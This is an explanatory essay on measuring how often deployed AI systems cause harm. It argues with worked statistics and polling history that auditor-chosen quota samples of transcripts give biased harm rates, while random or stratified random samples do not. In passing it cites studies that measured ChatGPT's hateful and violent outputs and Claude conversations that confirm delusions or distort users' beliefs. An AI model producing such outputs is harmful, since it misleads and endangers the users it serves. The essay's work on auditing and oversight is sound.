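# Why quotas of transcripts chosen by auditors cannot show how often a deployed AI system causes harm

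## Harm rates, transcripts and random samples

A transcript is the stored record of one conversation with an AI system, or of one session of an AI agent working on a task. Companies that run these systems hold millions of transcripts, so an auditor can read only some of them. The auditor might read a fixed number of each kind, say 1,000 that an automatic filter has marked as suspicious and 1,000 ordinary ones, and choose the individual transcripts by judgment. Such an audit can find serious failures, but it cannot show the system's harm rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all transcripts from a stated product and period that contain a defined harmful behaviour.

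### What a harm rate is for

In much safety testing of AI models, testers try to find out whether anyone can get a model to misbehave, and they choose prompts that make misbehavior likely. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), on how the chatbot treats users in distress, includes scores from tests of this kind. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use by the public.

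A harm rate measures how often a harmful behaviour happens in ordinary use. It can help a company decide whether to release a model and judge whether its last release made things worse. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT across four of OpenAI's releases. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful output rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply by the model), while "violent wrongdoing" output fell from 24.9 to 15.9. Both models produced both kinds of output, so a test of whether each model could produce them would have shown no difference.

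A harm rate can also be used to estimate the number of cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that 0.076% of the conversations they examined with Anthropic's Claude carried a severe risk of leaving users with distorted beliefs. They calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

People outside the companies want these figures too. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, name governments, AI safety organisations and independent researchers among those who need to evaluate how models behave under realistic conditions. Facebook (2019) described an older version of the same measure for social media. The company samples what its users see to find how much of it breaks the rules, which it compared to the way regulators sample the air to find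 the concentration of nitrogen dioxide. The result includes violating posts that nobody detected or reported, which a count of removals would leave out.

### Unit, period, product and definition

A harm rate can differ several-fold depending on whether it is measured per user or per message. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures count signs of trouble in users rather than bad replies by the model, but the arithmetic is the same. If a user sends 100 messages in a week and one shows such signs, that is one case among 100 messages, but the user still counts as a whole case in the per-user rate.

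The harm rate depends on the unit counted. Suppose 200,000 users have a million conversations of ten replies each, and 3,990 of those conversations, each with a different user, contain one harmful reply. The rate is about 0.04% per reply, 0.4% per conversation and 2% per user. All three are correct, and which one to report depends on the concern being addressed. Facebook counts views because content causes harm when people see it, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* also separates views from viewers, so a person who looks at the same post every morning for a week adds seven views and one viewer. The calculations below use the transcript as the unit.

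The period a rate covers matters because rates change over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions make that comparison less clear. A rate for "GPT-5.2" without dates is therefore somewhat imprecise. To check their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues used a fixed window from 7 to 21 days after release.

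Their main figures cover ChatGPT conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from outside developers' software, the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Harm could be more or less common in the excluded traffic. The mix of uses can also greatly affect the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for "disempowerment" (distorted beliefs, or value judgments and decisions handed over to the AI) in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, against less than 1% of those on software development. A product that attracted more programmers would therefore have a lower overall rate even if the model stayed the same.

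A harm rate also depends on how harm is defined. The 0.076% in the same study is the share of conversations with severe *potential* to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the model confirms a delusion. Conversations with signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief made up 0.048%. The researchers think this second figure is probably too low, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to tell the chatbot. A person or a language model also has to apply the definition to each transcript. Either can make mistakes, but the worked examples below assume a grader that makes none.

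### A log with a known answer

Nobody knows the true harm rate of a real log, so it is hard to tell whether a method of estimating it works. An invented log avoids this problem because its harm rate is known. The example log holds 1,000,000 transcripts from one product over one period. Of these, 10,000 are flagged, meaning that a classifier, a rule or a user's report has marked them as possibly harmful.

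| | Transcripts | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Whole log | 1,000,000 | 3,990 | 0.399% |

In this log, 30% of flagged transcripts are harmful, which is the precision of the flags. Of the unflagged transcripts, 0.1% are harmful, and "miss rate" here means that share. (Elsewhere the term often means the share of harmful items that a filter fails to catch, which is about a quarter in this log.) The true harm rate is 0.399%, and an auditor who could read only 2,000 transcripts would want an estimate close to that.

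### Drawing at random

In *Can we rely on non-probability sampling?*, an article for the French statistics institute INSEE, Ardilly (2023) gives two requirements for a random sample. There must be a complete list of the population without duplicates, which statisticians call a sampling frame, and an algorithm that picks from the list at random, with no human intervention. Together they determine each item's inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. Pollsters often struggle to get such a list, but a company with a log of transcripts already has one, at least for the traffic it stores.

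In the simplest design, a computer numbers the transcripts from 1 to 1,000,000 and draws 2,000 of the numbers, with every set of 2,000 equally likely. Each transcript then has an inclusion probability of 2,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.002. Each sampled transcript has a weight of 1/0.002 = 500, which means it stands for 500 transcripts in the log.

The chances need not be equal. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson with the general rule, which is to give every sampled item a weight inversely proportional to its inclusion probability. For a count of harmful transcripts, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is

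estimated number harmful = sum of *y* / *π* over the sampled transcripts,

where *y* is 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a harmless one, and *π* is the transcript's inclusion probability. Dividing the result by the size of the log gives the rate.

A harmful transcript enters the sample with probability *π*. If it does, it adds 1/*π* to the estimate, and otherwise it adds nothing. Over many repetitions of the draw, it therefore adds *π* × 1/*π* = 1 on average. The same holds for every harmful transcript, so in the example log the estimates average 3,990, the true count. The auditor has to know *π*, and it has to be above zero for every transcript, because a kind of harm with no chance of entering the sample adds nothing to any estimate, however often the auditor repeats the draw. Nobody has to know beforehand which transcripts are harmful or what harmful ones tend to look like.

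A random sample can still give the wrong rate by chance. A sample of 2,000 transcripts from the example log contains eight harmful ones on average. Finding exactly eight gives an estimate of 8 × 500 = 4,000 harmful transcripts in the log, or 0.4%, while finding five gives 0.25% and finding eleven gives 0.55%. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* is the sample size. Here it is 0.14 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, 0.28 points. A symmetrical margin is crude with so few harmful cases. The Wilson method, which Sharma and colleagues use for their intervals, gives a range of 0.20% to 0.79% for eight cases in 2,000.

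That is a wide range, but the auditor can calculate it from the sample and roughly halve it by reading four times as many transcripts. Statistics Canada's *Sampling and Weighting Technical Report, Census of Population, 2016* gives the same reasons for preferring random samples when drawing conclusions about a whole population: one can calculate the chance of selection and estimate the sampling error.

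### When the sample contains no harm

A random sample of 200 transcripts from the example log has a 45% chance of containing no harmful ones. The estimated rate would then be zero, which is wrong, but the sample still sets an upper limit on the true rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* transcripts with no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Therefore, if *n* random transcripts contain no harm, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule of three". For 200 transcripts with no harm, the upper limit is 1.5%.

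*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, who were then publishing series of keyhole operations. None of these series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule, the smallest series was still compatible with a risk of 12 in 100, and the largest with a risk of 4 in 1,000.

Under the rule of three, an auditor who wants to show that a harm's rate is below 0.01% needs 30,000 random transcripts with no instance of that harm. Williams and colleagues worked with about 700,000 randomly sampled items, for which the rule would give a ceiling of about 0.0004%. Their own threshold for ruling out a new type of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, nearly seven times as high. It was higher because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least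 ten times, and because they split the 5% allowance for error among as many as ten new types.

The rule of three depends on random selection. If an auditor picks 1,000 transcripts by judgment and finds no harm, 3/1,000 is not a valid upper limit on the harm rate, because (1 − *p*) is no longer the chance that the next transcript is clean. Drug safety has a similar restriction. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, and advises against estimating their frequency from the reports that people happen to send in.

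### Quota samples and stratified random samples

Only about 20 of the 2,000 transcripts in a simple random sample would carry a flag. An auditor who expects to learn most from flagged transcripts can get more of them by deciding in advance to read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts. Each category with a fixed number of places is called a cell. Quota samples and stratified random samples both start this way but differ in how the auditor fills the places.

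| | Quota sample | Stratified random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per cell | 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged |
| How they are chosen within a cell | A person or program picks by judgment | A computer draws at random |
| Inclusion probability | Unknown | 1 in 10 if flagged, 1 in 990 if unflagged |
| Weight | Unknown | 10 if flagged, 990 if unflagged |

On average the stratified random sample contains 300 harmful transcripts from the flagged cell and one from the unflagged cell. The raw share is 301 in 2,000, or about 15%, nearly 38 times the true rate. With the weights, the estimate is 300 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 3,990 harmful transcripts, or 0.399%. The estimate still varies by chance, mostly because each harmful transcript from the unflagged cell counts for 990. If the flagged cell yields 300 harmful transcripts, the estimate is 0.3% when the unflagged cell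 yields none and about 0.5% when it yields two.

Statisticians have long argued over the two methods. De Waal and Scholtus date modern sampling theory from a 1934 paper in which Jerzy Neyman showed the benefits of stratified random sampling over the then-favoured approach of building a sample as a miniature of the population. Opinion pollsters use quotas for the same purpose, matching the proportion of women or pensioners in the sample to that in the population. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* describes quota surveys as widely used and able to succeed under certain conditions. The auditor's quotas do not produce a miniature, because half the sample is flagged, compared with only 1% of the log.

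Ardilly attributes the missing probabilities to the partly subjective way people fill quotas, not to a weakness in the mathematics. Suppose a quota sample of the example log also contained 300 harmful flagged transcripts and one harmful unflagged one. If the auditor had skimmed the flagged transcripts for alarming openings, each harmful one probably had a better than 1-in-10 chance of selection and should count for fewer than 10 transcripts. To calculate how many fewer, the auditor would need to know how many harmful and harmless transcripts were among those selected and among the thousands that nobody went on to read.

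## How quota sampling works and where its bias comes from

Opinion pollsters used quota sampling long before anyone audited transcripts. Interviewers chose which people to interview to fill each quota, so some people were more likely to be selected than others, and nobody can work out those chances afterwards.

### From quota sheet to finished sample

Pollsters start from census figures. The American Historical Association's *Are Opinion Polls Useful?* (1946) described how polling organisations worked out what share of the population belonged to each type, then told each interviewer exactly how many people of each type to interview. They divided people mainly by region, kind of community, standard of living, sex and age. In one 1944 national sample of 2,523 adults, 46% were men and 47% were under 40. An interviewer doing 20 interviews for such a survey might have to find nine men and eleven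 women, with nine of the twenty under 40.

The interviewer then decides whom to approach, and can choose anyone who fits a category (Yang and Banamah, 2014, *Quota Sampling as an Alternative to Probability Sampling?*). Ardilly notes that interviewers with this freedom tend to choose people who look "easy" to approach. In *Revisiting Public Opinion in the 1930s and 1940s*, Berinsky, Powell and colleagues (2011) found that such choices skewed old American polls, whose interviewers preferred safer neighbourhoods and approachable people. Gallup had set no quota for education, and almost 30% of a typical Gallup sample from 1940 had attended college, compared with about 11% of the population in that year's census.

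Some people refuse to be interviewed, and others are out. An interviewer working from a random sample must go back for the particular person selected, but a quota interviewer can try next door. The completed quota sheet holds the planned 20 interviews, with no record of how many people refused or never came to the door. Ardilly points out that users of the data may therefore think nobody refused.

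With a random sample, researchers can tell how many of the people they selected did not respond. Yang and Banamah drew 40 names at random from a student society's membership list. Nine people answered the questionnaire at once, 17 had answered after one reminder, and 27 after two. The researchers knew that 13 people were missing and could see whether the answers changed as more reluctant people responded. A quota interviewer would have replaced the 31 who did not answer at once with more willing members.

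To show how this affects a result, Ardilly imagines a survey of how people spend their time, with quotas for sex and age. Interviewers work mostly during the day, when most people with jobs are at work. They find the right numbers of men and women of each age, but too many unemployed people and too few of the workers they could reach only early in the morning, late in the evening or at night. The pollster can add a quota for employment and send interviewers out at weekends. But another characteristic may still affect both how people spend their time and who gives an interview, and the pollster cannot set a quota for it without knowing about it.

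In 1975 and 1976, the National Opinion Research Center used random selection for half of its General Social Survey and quotas for the other half. Stephenson (1978), in *A Comparison of Full-Probability and Probability-with-Quotas Sampling Techniques*, reports that 66% of the men in the random half worked full time, compared with 52% in the quota half. Interviewers had an employment quota for women but not for men, and among women the two halves did not differ.

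The random half had too many women (about 58%), probably because more men refused, whereas the quotas held the other half to 52–53%. Stephenson made 455 comparisons between the halves, excluding employment, sex, household size and a few related items, and found significant differences in 23 (5%), about as many as chance alone would produce. Quota selection had distorted the answers related to being at home but not most others. This is less reassuring for an audit, because an auditor who picks transcripts that look harmful is selecting on what the audit is supposed to measure.

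### The bias inside a cell

The bias can be calculated when the chances of selection are known. Suppose one cell of a time-use survey covers 1,000 men aged 30 to 49. Of these, 700 have jobs and do 2 hours of housework a day, and 300 have no job and do 5 hours. The true average is 2.9 hours. A daytime interviewer has a 1% chance of interviewing each man with a job and a 3% chance of interviewing each man without one. On average, the interviewer finds seven men with jobs and nine without, and these sixteen men average 3.7 hours of housework a day. They are all the right sex and age for the quota, but the estimate is 0.8 hours too high.

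The same calculation works for any cell. Let *π* be a member's inclusion probability and *y* the outcome, such as hours of housework. The expected number of people in the sample is the sum of *π* over the cell, and the expected total of their outcomes is the sum of *πy*. The sample average will therefore tend towards

sum of *πy* / sum of *π*.

Dividing the top and the bottom by the number of members gives the mean of *πy* divided by the mean of *π*. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so the mean of *πy* equals (mean of *π*) × (mean of *y*) + Cov(*π*, *y*). Dividing this by the mean of *π* leaves the true average plus an error:

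bias = Cov(*π*, *y*) / mean of *π*.

For the men in the example, the covariance is 0.0126 and the mean chance of selection is 0.016, so the bias is 0.79 hours. Ardilly gives the same formula, summed over all the cells of a survey.

The bias is zero if everyone in the cell has the same chance of selection, if everyone has the same outcome, or if both vary but are uncorrelated. A random draw within the cell makes the chances equal. Defenders of quotas usually assume instead that people in the same category are nearly alike in whatever the survey measures. *Non-probability sampling*, a textbook chapter, argues that outcomes within a category are never constant in practice, and that equal chances are hard to achieve without a computer, even for experienced staff. For transcripts, constant outcomes would mean that either all the flagged transcripts were harmful or none were.

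### The selection ratio

When the outcome is simply harmful or harmless, the bias has a simpler form. Suppose a cell contains *H* harmful transcripts, with an average inclusion probability of *π*₁, and *L* harmless ones, with an average of *π*₀. The sample will contain about *Hπ*₁ harmful transcripts and *Lπ*₀ harmless ones. The odds of harm are the number of harmful transcripts divided by the number of harmless ones, so

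odds in the sample = (*H* / *L*) × (*π*₁ / *π*₀) = true odds × selection ratio.

The selection ratio is a harmful transcript's chance of being chosen divided by a harmless one's. Random selection within the cell makes it 1.

Suppose an auditor uses judgment to fill quotas of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts from the example log. The auditor finds 600 harmful transcripts in the flagged cell and 20 in the unflagged cell, while random draws would have yielded about 300 and 1.

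| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts in the log | 3,000 | 990 |
| Harmless transcripts in the log | 7,000 | 989,010 |
| Harmful transcripts chosen | 600 (1 in 5) | 20 (about 1 in 50) |
| Harmless transcripts chosen | 400 (1 in 17.5) | 980 (about 1 in 1,009) |
| True odds of harm | 0.43 | 0.0010 |
| Odds in the sample | 1.5 | 0.0204 |
| Selection ratio | 3.5 | about 20 |

Altogether, 620 of the 2,000 transcripts are harmful, a raw share of 31%, which is nearly 78 times the true rate of 0.399%. Some of the excess comes from giving half the places to flagged transcripts, which alone raised the raw share of the stratified random sample to about 15%. The auditor can correct for this because they know how many transcripts are in each cell. The rest comes from the choices within cells, and the auditor cannot estimate its size from the cell sizes.

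An auditor can produce a selection ratio of 20 without being reckless or especially good at spotting harm. Suppose 2% of unflagged transcripts have an alarming opening, and 40% of the harmful ones are among them. Then 19,800 transcripts have alarming openings, and 396 of those, or one in 50, are harmful. An auditor who skims openings and picks 1,000 of the alarming ones will find about 20 harmful transcripts. About 49 out of 50 choices are harmless, but the cell's apparent rate of harm is still 20 times too high.

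The bias is proportionally largest where harm is rare. In the flagged cell, a ratio of 3.5 doubles the share from 30% to 60%, and no ratio could push it above 100%. In the unflagged cell, which holds 99% of the log, the share is only 0.1%, so far below that limit that it rises almost in proportion to the ratio.

An auditor cannot work out the selection ratio from the sample alone. Twenty harmful transcripts in 1,000 could come from a cell with a true rate of 2% and a ratio of 1, a rate of 0.1% and a ratio of about 20, or a rate of 0.01% and a ratio of about 200. The ratio can also be below 1. If harm is more common in long agent sessions and the auditor avoids them, the ratio could be 0.5, and the same 20 cases would then be consistent with a true rate of 3.9%.

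### Why reading more does not help

With a random sample, the remedy for an imprecise estimate is to read more. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that explains why this fails when people choose the sample:

sample average − true average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, *n*/*N*, where *n* is the sample size and *N* the population size. The standard deviation of the outcome across the population is *σ*, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a harm with rate *p*. Meng calls *ρ* the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between the outcome and a variable that is 1 for items in the sample and 0 for the rest. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

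In the auditor's unflagged cell, the sample is 1,000 of 990,000 transcripts, so the middle factor is about 31.4, and *σ* is about 0.032. The auditor's figure of 2% is 1.9 percentage points too high, so *ρ* is about 0.019. This correlation is weak, but in a random sample *ρ* would typically differ from zero by only about 1/√(*N* − 1), or 0.001 in this cell. The auditor's error is therefore 19 times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. By Meng's measure, which compares average squared errors, the 1,000 transcripts give an estimate about as accurate as three random ones would.

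Meng found an even smaller correlation, about −0.005, between planning to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and answering a large election survey. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would estimate his support about as accurately as a random sample of 400.

A bigger sample may not reduce the error, because *ρ* can grow as *f* grows and the middle factor shrinks. Suppose the auditor reads 10,000 unflagged transcripts instead of 1,000, keeps the same selection ratio and finds 200 harmful ones. The middle factor falls from 31.4 to 9.9, *ρ* rises from 0.019 to 0.061, and the estimate is still 2%. Ardilly explains this with the covariance formula. Taking ten times as many items makes each item's inclusion probability about ten times as large, so the covariance and the mean probability both rise about tenfold and their ratio does not change. The error does disappear if the auditor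 reads every transcript in the cell.

*ρ* has tripled in this example, but the auditor has not become any worse at choosing. *Big data, big problems* (2021), part of a dispute about large vaccination surveys, also argues that a rise in the correlation need not mean more sampling bias, and it criticizes the measure for ignoring every other source of survey error. In a transcript audit, one such source would be a grader who mistakes harmless conversations for harmful ones.

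Reading more transcripts makes the wrong answer look more precise. For 20 harmful transcripts in 1,000, the usual 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 2.9%. For 200 in 10,000, it runs from 1.7% to 2.3%. The true rate is 0.1%, so both intervals miss it, and the narrower one is more misleading. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

### When a small quota sample can win

Quotas have the statistical advantage of reducing variance. A simple random sample of 200 transcripts from the example log contains two flagged transcripts on average, but it could contain none or five. Flagged transcripts are harmful much more often than unflagged ones, so this variation makes the estimate vary more. A quota of two flagged and 198 unflagged transcripts removes this source of variation.

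Variance shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias does not. Ardilly concludes that a quota sample can have a smaller total error than a simple random sample up to some critical size, and a larger one beyond it. He adds that non-random surveys rarely exceed 2,000 people and often have 1,000 or fewer.

The table shows the size of this advantage for the example log, where the true rate is 0.399%. It assumes that the quotas match the log, with one flagged transcript for every 99 unflagged ones, and that the auditor is almost neutral, with a selection ratio of 1.25 in each cell. The typical error, in percentage points, is the square root of the average squared error, which combines bias and chance.

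| Transcripts read | Simple random sample | Quota sample, selection ratio 1.25 | Stratified random sample with the same quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.446 | 0.425 | 0.393 |
| 2,000 | 0.141 | 0.151 | 0.124 |
| 20,000 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.039 |

The quota sample has a smaller typical error than the simple random sample until the auditor has read about 860 transcripts. This advantage is of little use, because with 200 transcripts the quota sample's typical error is larger than the rate the auditor is trying to estimate. With the earlier auditor's selection ratios of 3.5 and 20, the quota sample would have the larger error at every sample size.

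The stratified random sample does best throughout, because it has the same fixed composition as the quota sample without the bias. The gain in precision comes from the categories, so the auditor can keep it and let a computer choose the transcripts at random. Similarly, for surveys of a given sample size, Ardilly always prefers random selection unless the sample is very small, because statisticians know how to draw random samples that meet quotas.

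Pollsters may still prefer quotas because they save the cost of sending interviewers back to people who weren't home. Yang and Banamah cite a comparison from 1966 in which quota surveys cost on average about a third as much as random ones. Quotas don't offer this saving in an audit, because a randomly chosen transcript is always available to read.

Quotas can be useful without matching the population. Deville (1991), in *A theory of quota surveys*, found that disproportionate quotas sometimes improve precision a great deal, which supports the auditor's decision to read far more flagged transcripts than their share of the log. But calculating the precision of a quota sample requires assumptions about the interviewers who fill the quotas. One version of the theory assumes that every sample meeting the quotas is equally likely. Ardilly and colleagues (2023), in *Jean-Claude Deville's contributions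 to survey theory and official statistics*, call this assumption "pretty daring" because it requires interviewers to be completely neutral.

Experiments with real interviewers give less support to the claim that quotas reduce variance. Stuart's encyclopedia entry *Sample Surveys* describes a test in which the pollster gives each of ten interviewers a separate quota of the same kind, instead of one large quota to fill between them, and compares the ten results. Studies of this type found that quota samples varied considerably more than comparable random samples. Differences in whom interviewers approach can add more variance than the fixed categories remove.

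A company could run the same test by having several auditors fill identical quotas independently. If one found 5 harmful unflagged transcripts in 1,000 and another found 40, the results would depend heavily on who was choosing. Close agreement would be harder to interpret because, as Stuart warns, the method can measure variation between interviewers but does not remove the danger of selection bias. Ten auditors who all choose transcripts with alarming openings could each report about 20 harmful ones in a cell where a random draw of the same size would find one.

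## How quota polls compared with known results

Statisticians can check a hand-picked sample against the true figure when a census, an election or an official register provides one. In an Italian test from the 1920s, the sample matched the population closely on most of the characteristics its designers had controlled but often differed from it on others. Statisticians could not tell from a good match on the controls how large the other errors would be.

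### The Italian census sample

In November 1926, Italy's statistical institute had to clear the rooms that held the household forms from its 1921 census. It usually destroyed such forms, but its president decided to keep about 15% of them so that later researchers could study new questions. Gini and Galvani (1929), in *Di una applicazione del metodo rappresentativo all'ultimo censimento italiano della popolazione*, describe how they chose which forms to keep. They used a purposive sample, picking whole districts by judgment so that the sample's averages would match the country's, rather than filling quotas of people.

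Italy had 214 districts, not counting its newest provinces. Gini and Galvani calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of matching the national average income to within 1.5%. They decided that they could get a better match by choosing the districts carefully. Their seven controls were the birth, death and marriage rates, average income, altitude, the share of men working in agriculture and the share of people living in built-up centres.

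They listed the districts by birth rate, took every tenth one, and added a few so that the sample included all regions and both large and medium-sized cities. This first sample of 27 districts matched the national birth rate very well but was far off on other characteristics. They then added and swapped districts, checking the averages after each change, until they settled on 29.

All seven of Gini and Galvani's controls were within 10% of the national figure, the limit they set for a sufficient match. They then compared other features of the sample with the full census, adding two characteristics they had not controlled, population density and natural increase (births minus deaths).

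| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Averages of the seven controls | Four within 1.5%, one within 5%, two within 10% |
| Average natural increase | 2% off |
| Average population density | 11.5% off |
| How unevenly each of the nine characteristics was spread across districts | Seven of nine more than 10% off |
| Correlations between pairs of characteristics | 32 of 36 more than 10% off |

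The sample estimated natural increase well because that figure follows arithmetically from two of the controls. It estimated density poorly, and it left out the most crowded districts, including Naples and Milan. Some of the errors in the correlations look worse than they were. The correlation between marriage rates and income was off by 3,900%, but since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the true correlation must have been below about 0.03. Even so, the sample poorly represented how the characteristics were related, although it matched most of their averages closely.

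Gini and Galvani concluded that a sample can be representative only with respect to particular features, and that researchers can confirm this only for the features they have checked. They argued that a complete count is necessary if nobody wants to limit the future uses of the data in advance.

A sample can match the example log on the controls and still give the wrong harm rate. Suppose an auditor picks 20 flagged and 1,980 unflagged transcripts, so that 1% of the sample is flagged, as in the log. If the auditor's choices again make 60% of the flagged transcripts and 2% of the unflagged ones harmful, the sample's harm rate is 2.6%, more than six times the true 0.399%. The share of flagged transcripts matches because the auditor fixed it, so the match is no evidence that the transcripts chosen within each cell are representative.

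### Neyman's criticism

Statisticians in the 1920s commonly treated random and purposive selection as equally acceptable. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) used the Italian sample to argue against this view.

Neyman objected, among other things, that the sample contained too few units. It covered millions of people, but Gini and Galvani had chosen only 29 districts, some with about a million inhabitants. Neyman compared this to staking £100 on a single bet instead of making a hundred bets of £1. Italy also had 8,354 communes, and Brewer calculates in *The Second Controversy* that a 15% sample of them would have contained 1,200 or 1,300 units. Gini and Galvani had acknowledged that a random draw of communes would have given better results than a random draw of districts. They avoided communes partly because there were too many to choose by judgment,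 and partly because their boundaries kept changing.

Neyman also objected to the straight-line formula that Gini and Galvani had used to predict each district's value for a new characteristic from its controls. This formula assumes, for example, that income rises or falls by the same amount for every extra point on the birth rate. Neyman plotted income against the birth rate for the Italian districts and found that the relationship was far from straight.

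Neyman then showed the effect with four small artificial populations, making the relationship slightly more curved in each. For one choice of districts, the error of Gini and Galvani's estimate grew from 0 to 0.71, 1.43 and 2.14. An estimate that treated the same districts as a stratified sample was 0.08 too low in all four populations. He admitted that he could have built an example in which the stratified estimate did worse, but its accuracy would not have depended on the shape of the relationship.

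An auditor who matches a sample to the log's average conversation length makes a similar assumption. If harm occurs mainly in the longest conversations, two samples with the same average length can contain very different amounts of harm.

By Gini and Galvani's own calculation, 29 random districts would probably have matched the national income less closely than the 29 they chose. Neyman's main complaint was that nobody could tell how accurate a purposive sample was without the full census. He accepted that the method might sometimes give perfect results, but credited these to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck".

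Neyman had instead recommended a stratified random sample for a survey of Polish workers. The Polish researchers divided the country into 113 strata and drew 1,621 small areas, averaging about 250 people each, from a total of 123,383. The census figures for checking the results were not yet available, but Neyman could still calculate that the error in certain actuarial figures based on the survey had only a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding 4.5%.

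Galvani later came to favor random selection. In 1951 he wrote that a purposive sample cannot count as representative for characteristics that were not used to choose it, according to Langel and Tillé's *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* (2011). Random samples can also match known averages, so the controls were not the mistake in the Italian sample.

### The American polls of 1936 and 1948

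Quota sampling became well regarded after the US presidential election of 1936. The magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a mailed poll and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose with about 43% of the vote. He won with 61%. George Gallup, whose interviewers filled quotas, correctly predicted the winner with a sample of 50,000. According to the textbook chapter *Sample Surveys*, he also predicted the *Digest*'s forecast to within about 1%.

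Lusinchi (2012), in *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, reanalysed the surviving evidence and attributed the *Digest*'s failure to who chose to return the ballots. The usual explanation is that the magazine took names from telephone and car registration lists, which left out poorer voters. If Lusinchi is right, the *Digest* had a volunteer sample, and the 1936 election shows that quotas can do much better than volunteers but provides little evidence about how quotas compare with random selection.

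Gallup's own forecast was seven points off, an error that people at the time considered astoundingly small (Lusinchi, 2018). A simple random sample of 50,000 would have had a standard error of about 0.2 points, so Gallup's error was more than 30 times as large as chance would typically produce. He still predicted the right winner because Roosevelt won by such a large margin.

The 1948 race was closer. Gallup and his two main rivals, Archibald Crossley and Elmo Roper, all used quotas and all expected Thomas Dewey to beat President Harry Truman. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* gives their forecasts in whole percentages.

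| | Truman | Dewey | Others | Dewey's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossley | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Gallup | 44 | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Roper | 38 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Result | 50 | 45 | 5 | −5 |

Gallup's error was smaller than in 1936, but this time it led Gallup to predict the wrong winner. Picking the winner is a poor test of a poll's method because it depends on how close the election is.

The quotas may not have caused the error in 1948. Time magazine reported that Gallup attributed it to Truman winning back supporters of Henry Wallace, a third-party candidate, and to many undecided voters choosing Truman. If so, a perfect random sample taken on the same days would also have been wrong. History News Network notes that Gallup's data showed Truman gaining ground towards the end of the campaign.

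A rough calculation shows how much these explanations would have to cover. In *Time*'s report, Gallup's final figures were 44.5% for Truman and 49.5% for Dewey. Suppose they were exactly right for voters who had already decided, and that three-quarters of the remaining voters chose Truman and one-quarter Dewey. If a share *u* of all voters decided late, Truman's final share would be

44.5 × (1 − *u*) + 75 × *u*.

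Late decisions could explain Gallup's whole error, but only if about 18% of voters decided late and favored Truman three to one. Truman's share would then be 50% and Dewey's 45%, both of which match the result. Explaining Roper's error the same way would take about a third of voters deciding late.

The gap between the forecasts and the result does not measure quota bias, because it does not separate error due to late decisions from error due to the choice of people to interview. Within days of the election, the Social Science Research Council, an American research body, appointed a committee to investigate. Mosteller and colleagues (1949) wrote its report, *The pre-election polls of 1948*.

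The committee had reasons not to dwell on quotas. Lusinchi describes how social scientists were then seeking a place in the planned National Science Foundation, and many of them regarded the sample survey as their best tool. Polling specialists were already arguing over quotas and random selection, and the committee kept that dispute from becoming the main focus. The critics had interests too. Rensis Likert, who blamed the pollsters' outdated methods in the press that November, directed a research centre that was a leading user of random samples.

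The statistician W. Edwards Deming had explained in 1947 why Gallup's earlier successes were weak evidence. In a passage that Lusinchi quotes, he argued that even years of apparent success with a judgment procedure give no objective prediction of how the next survey will turn out, unless someone can explain why the procedure works. Pollsters learn on election day how wrong they were, but an auditor who picks transcripts by judgment may never find out, because there is no official count of harmful transcripts to check against.

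### Comparisons in Britain

Researchers can also compare quota and random samples directly, by asking people in both the same questions. This avoids the problem of late changes of mind. Moser and Stuart (1953) made the classic comparison in Britain, in *An experimental study of quota sampling*.

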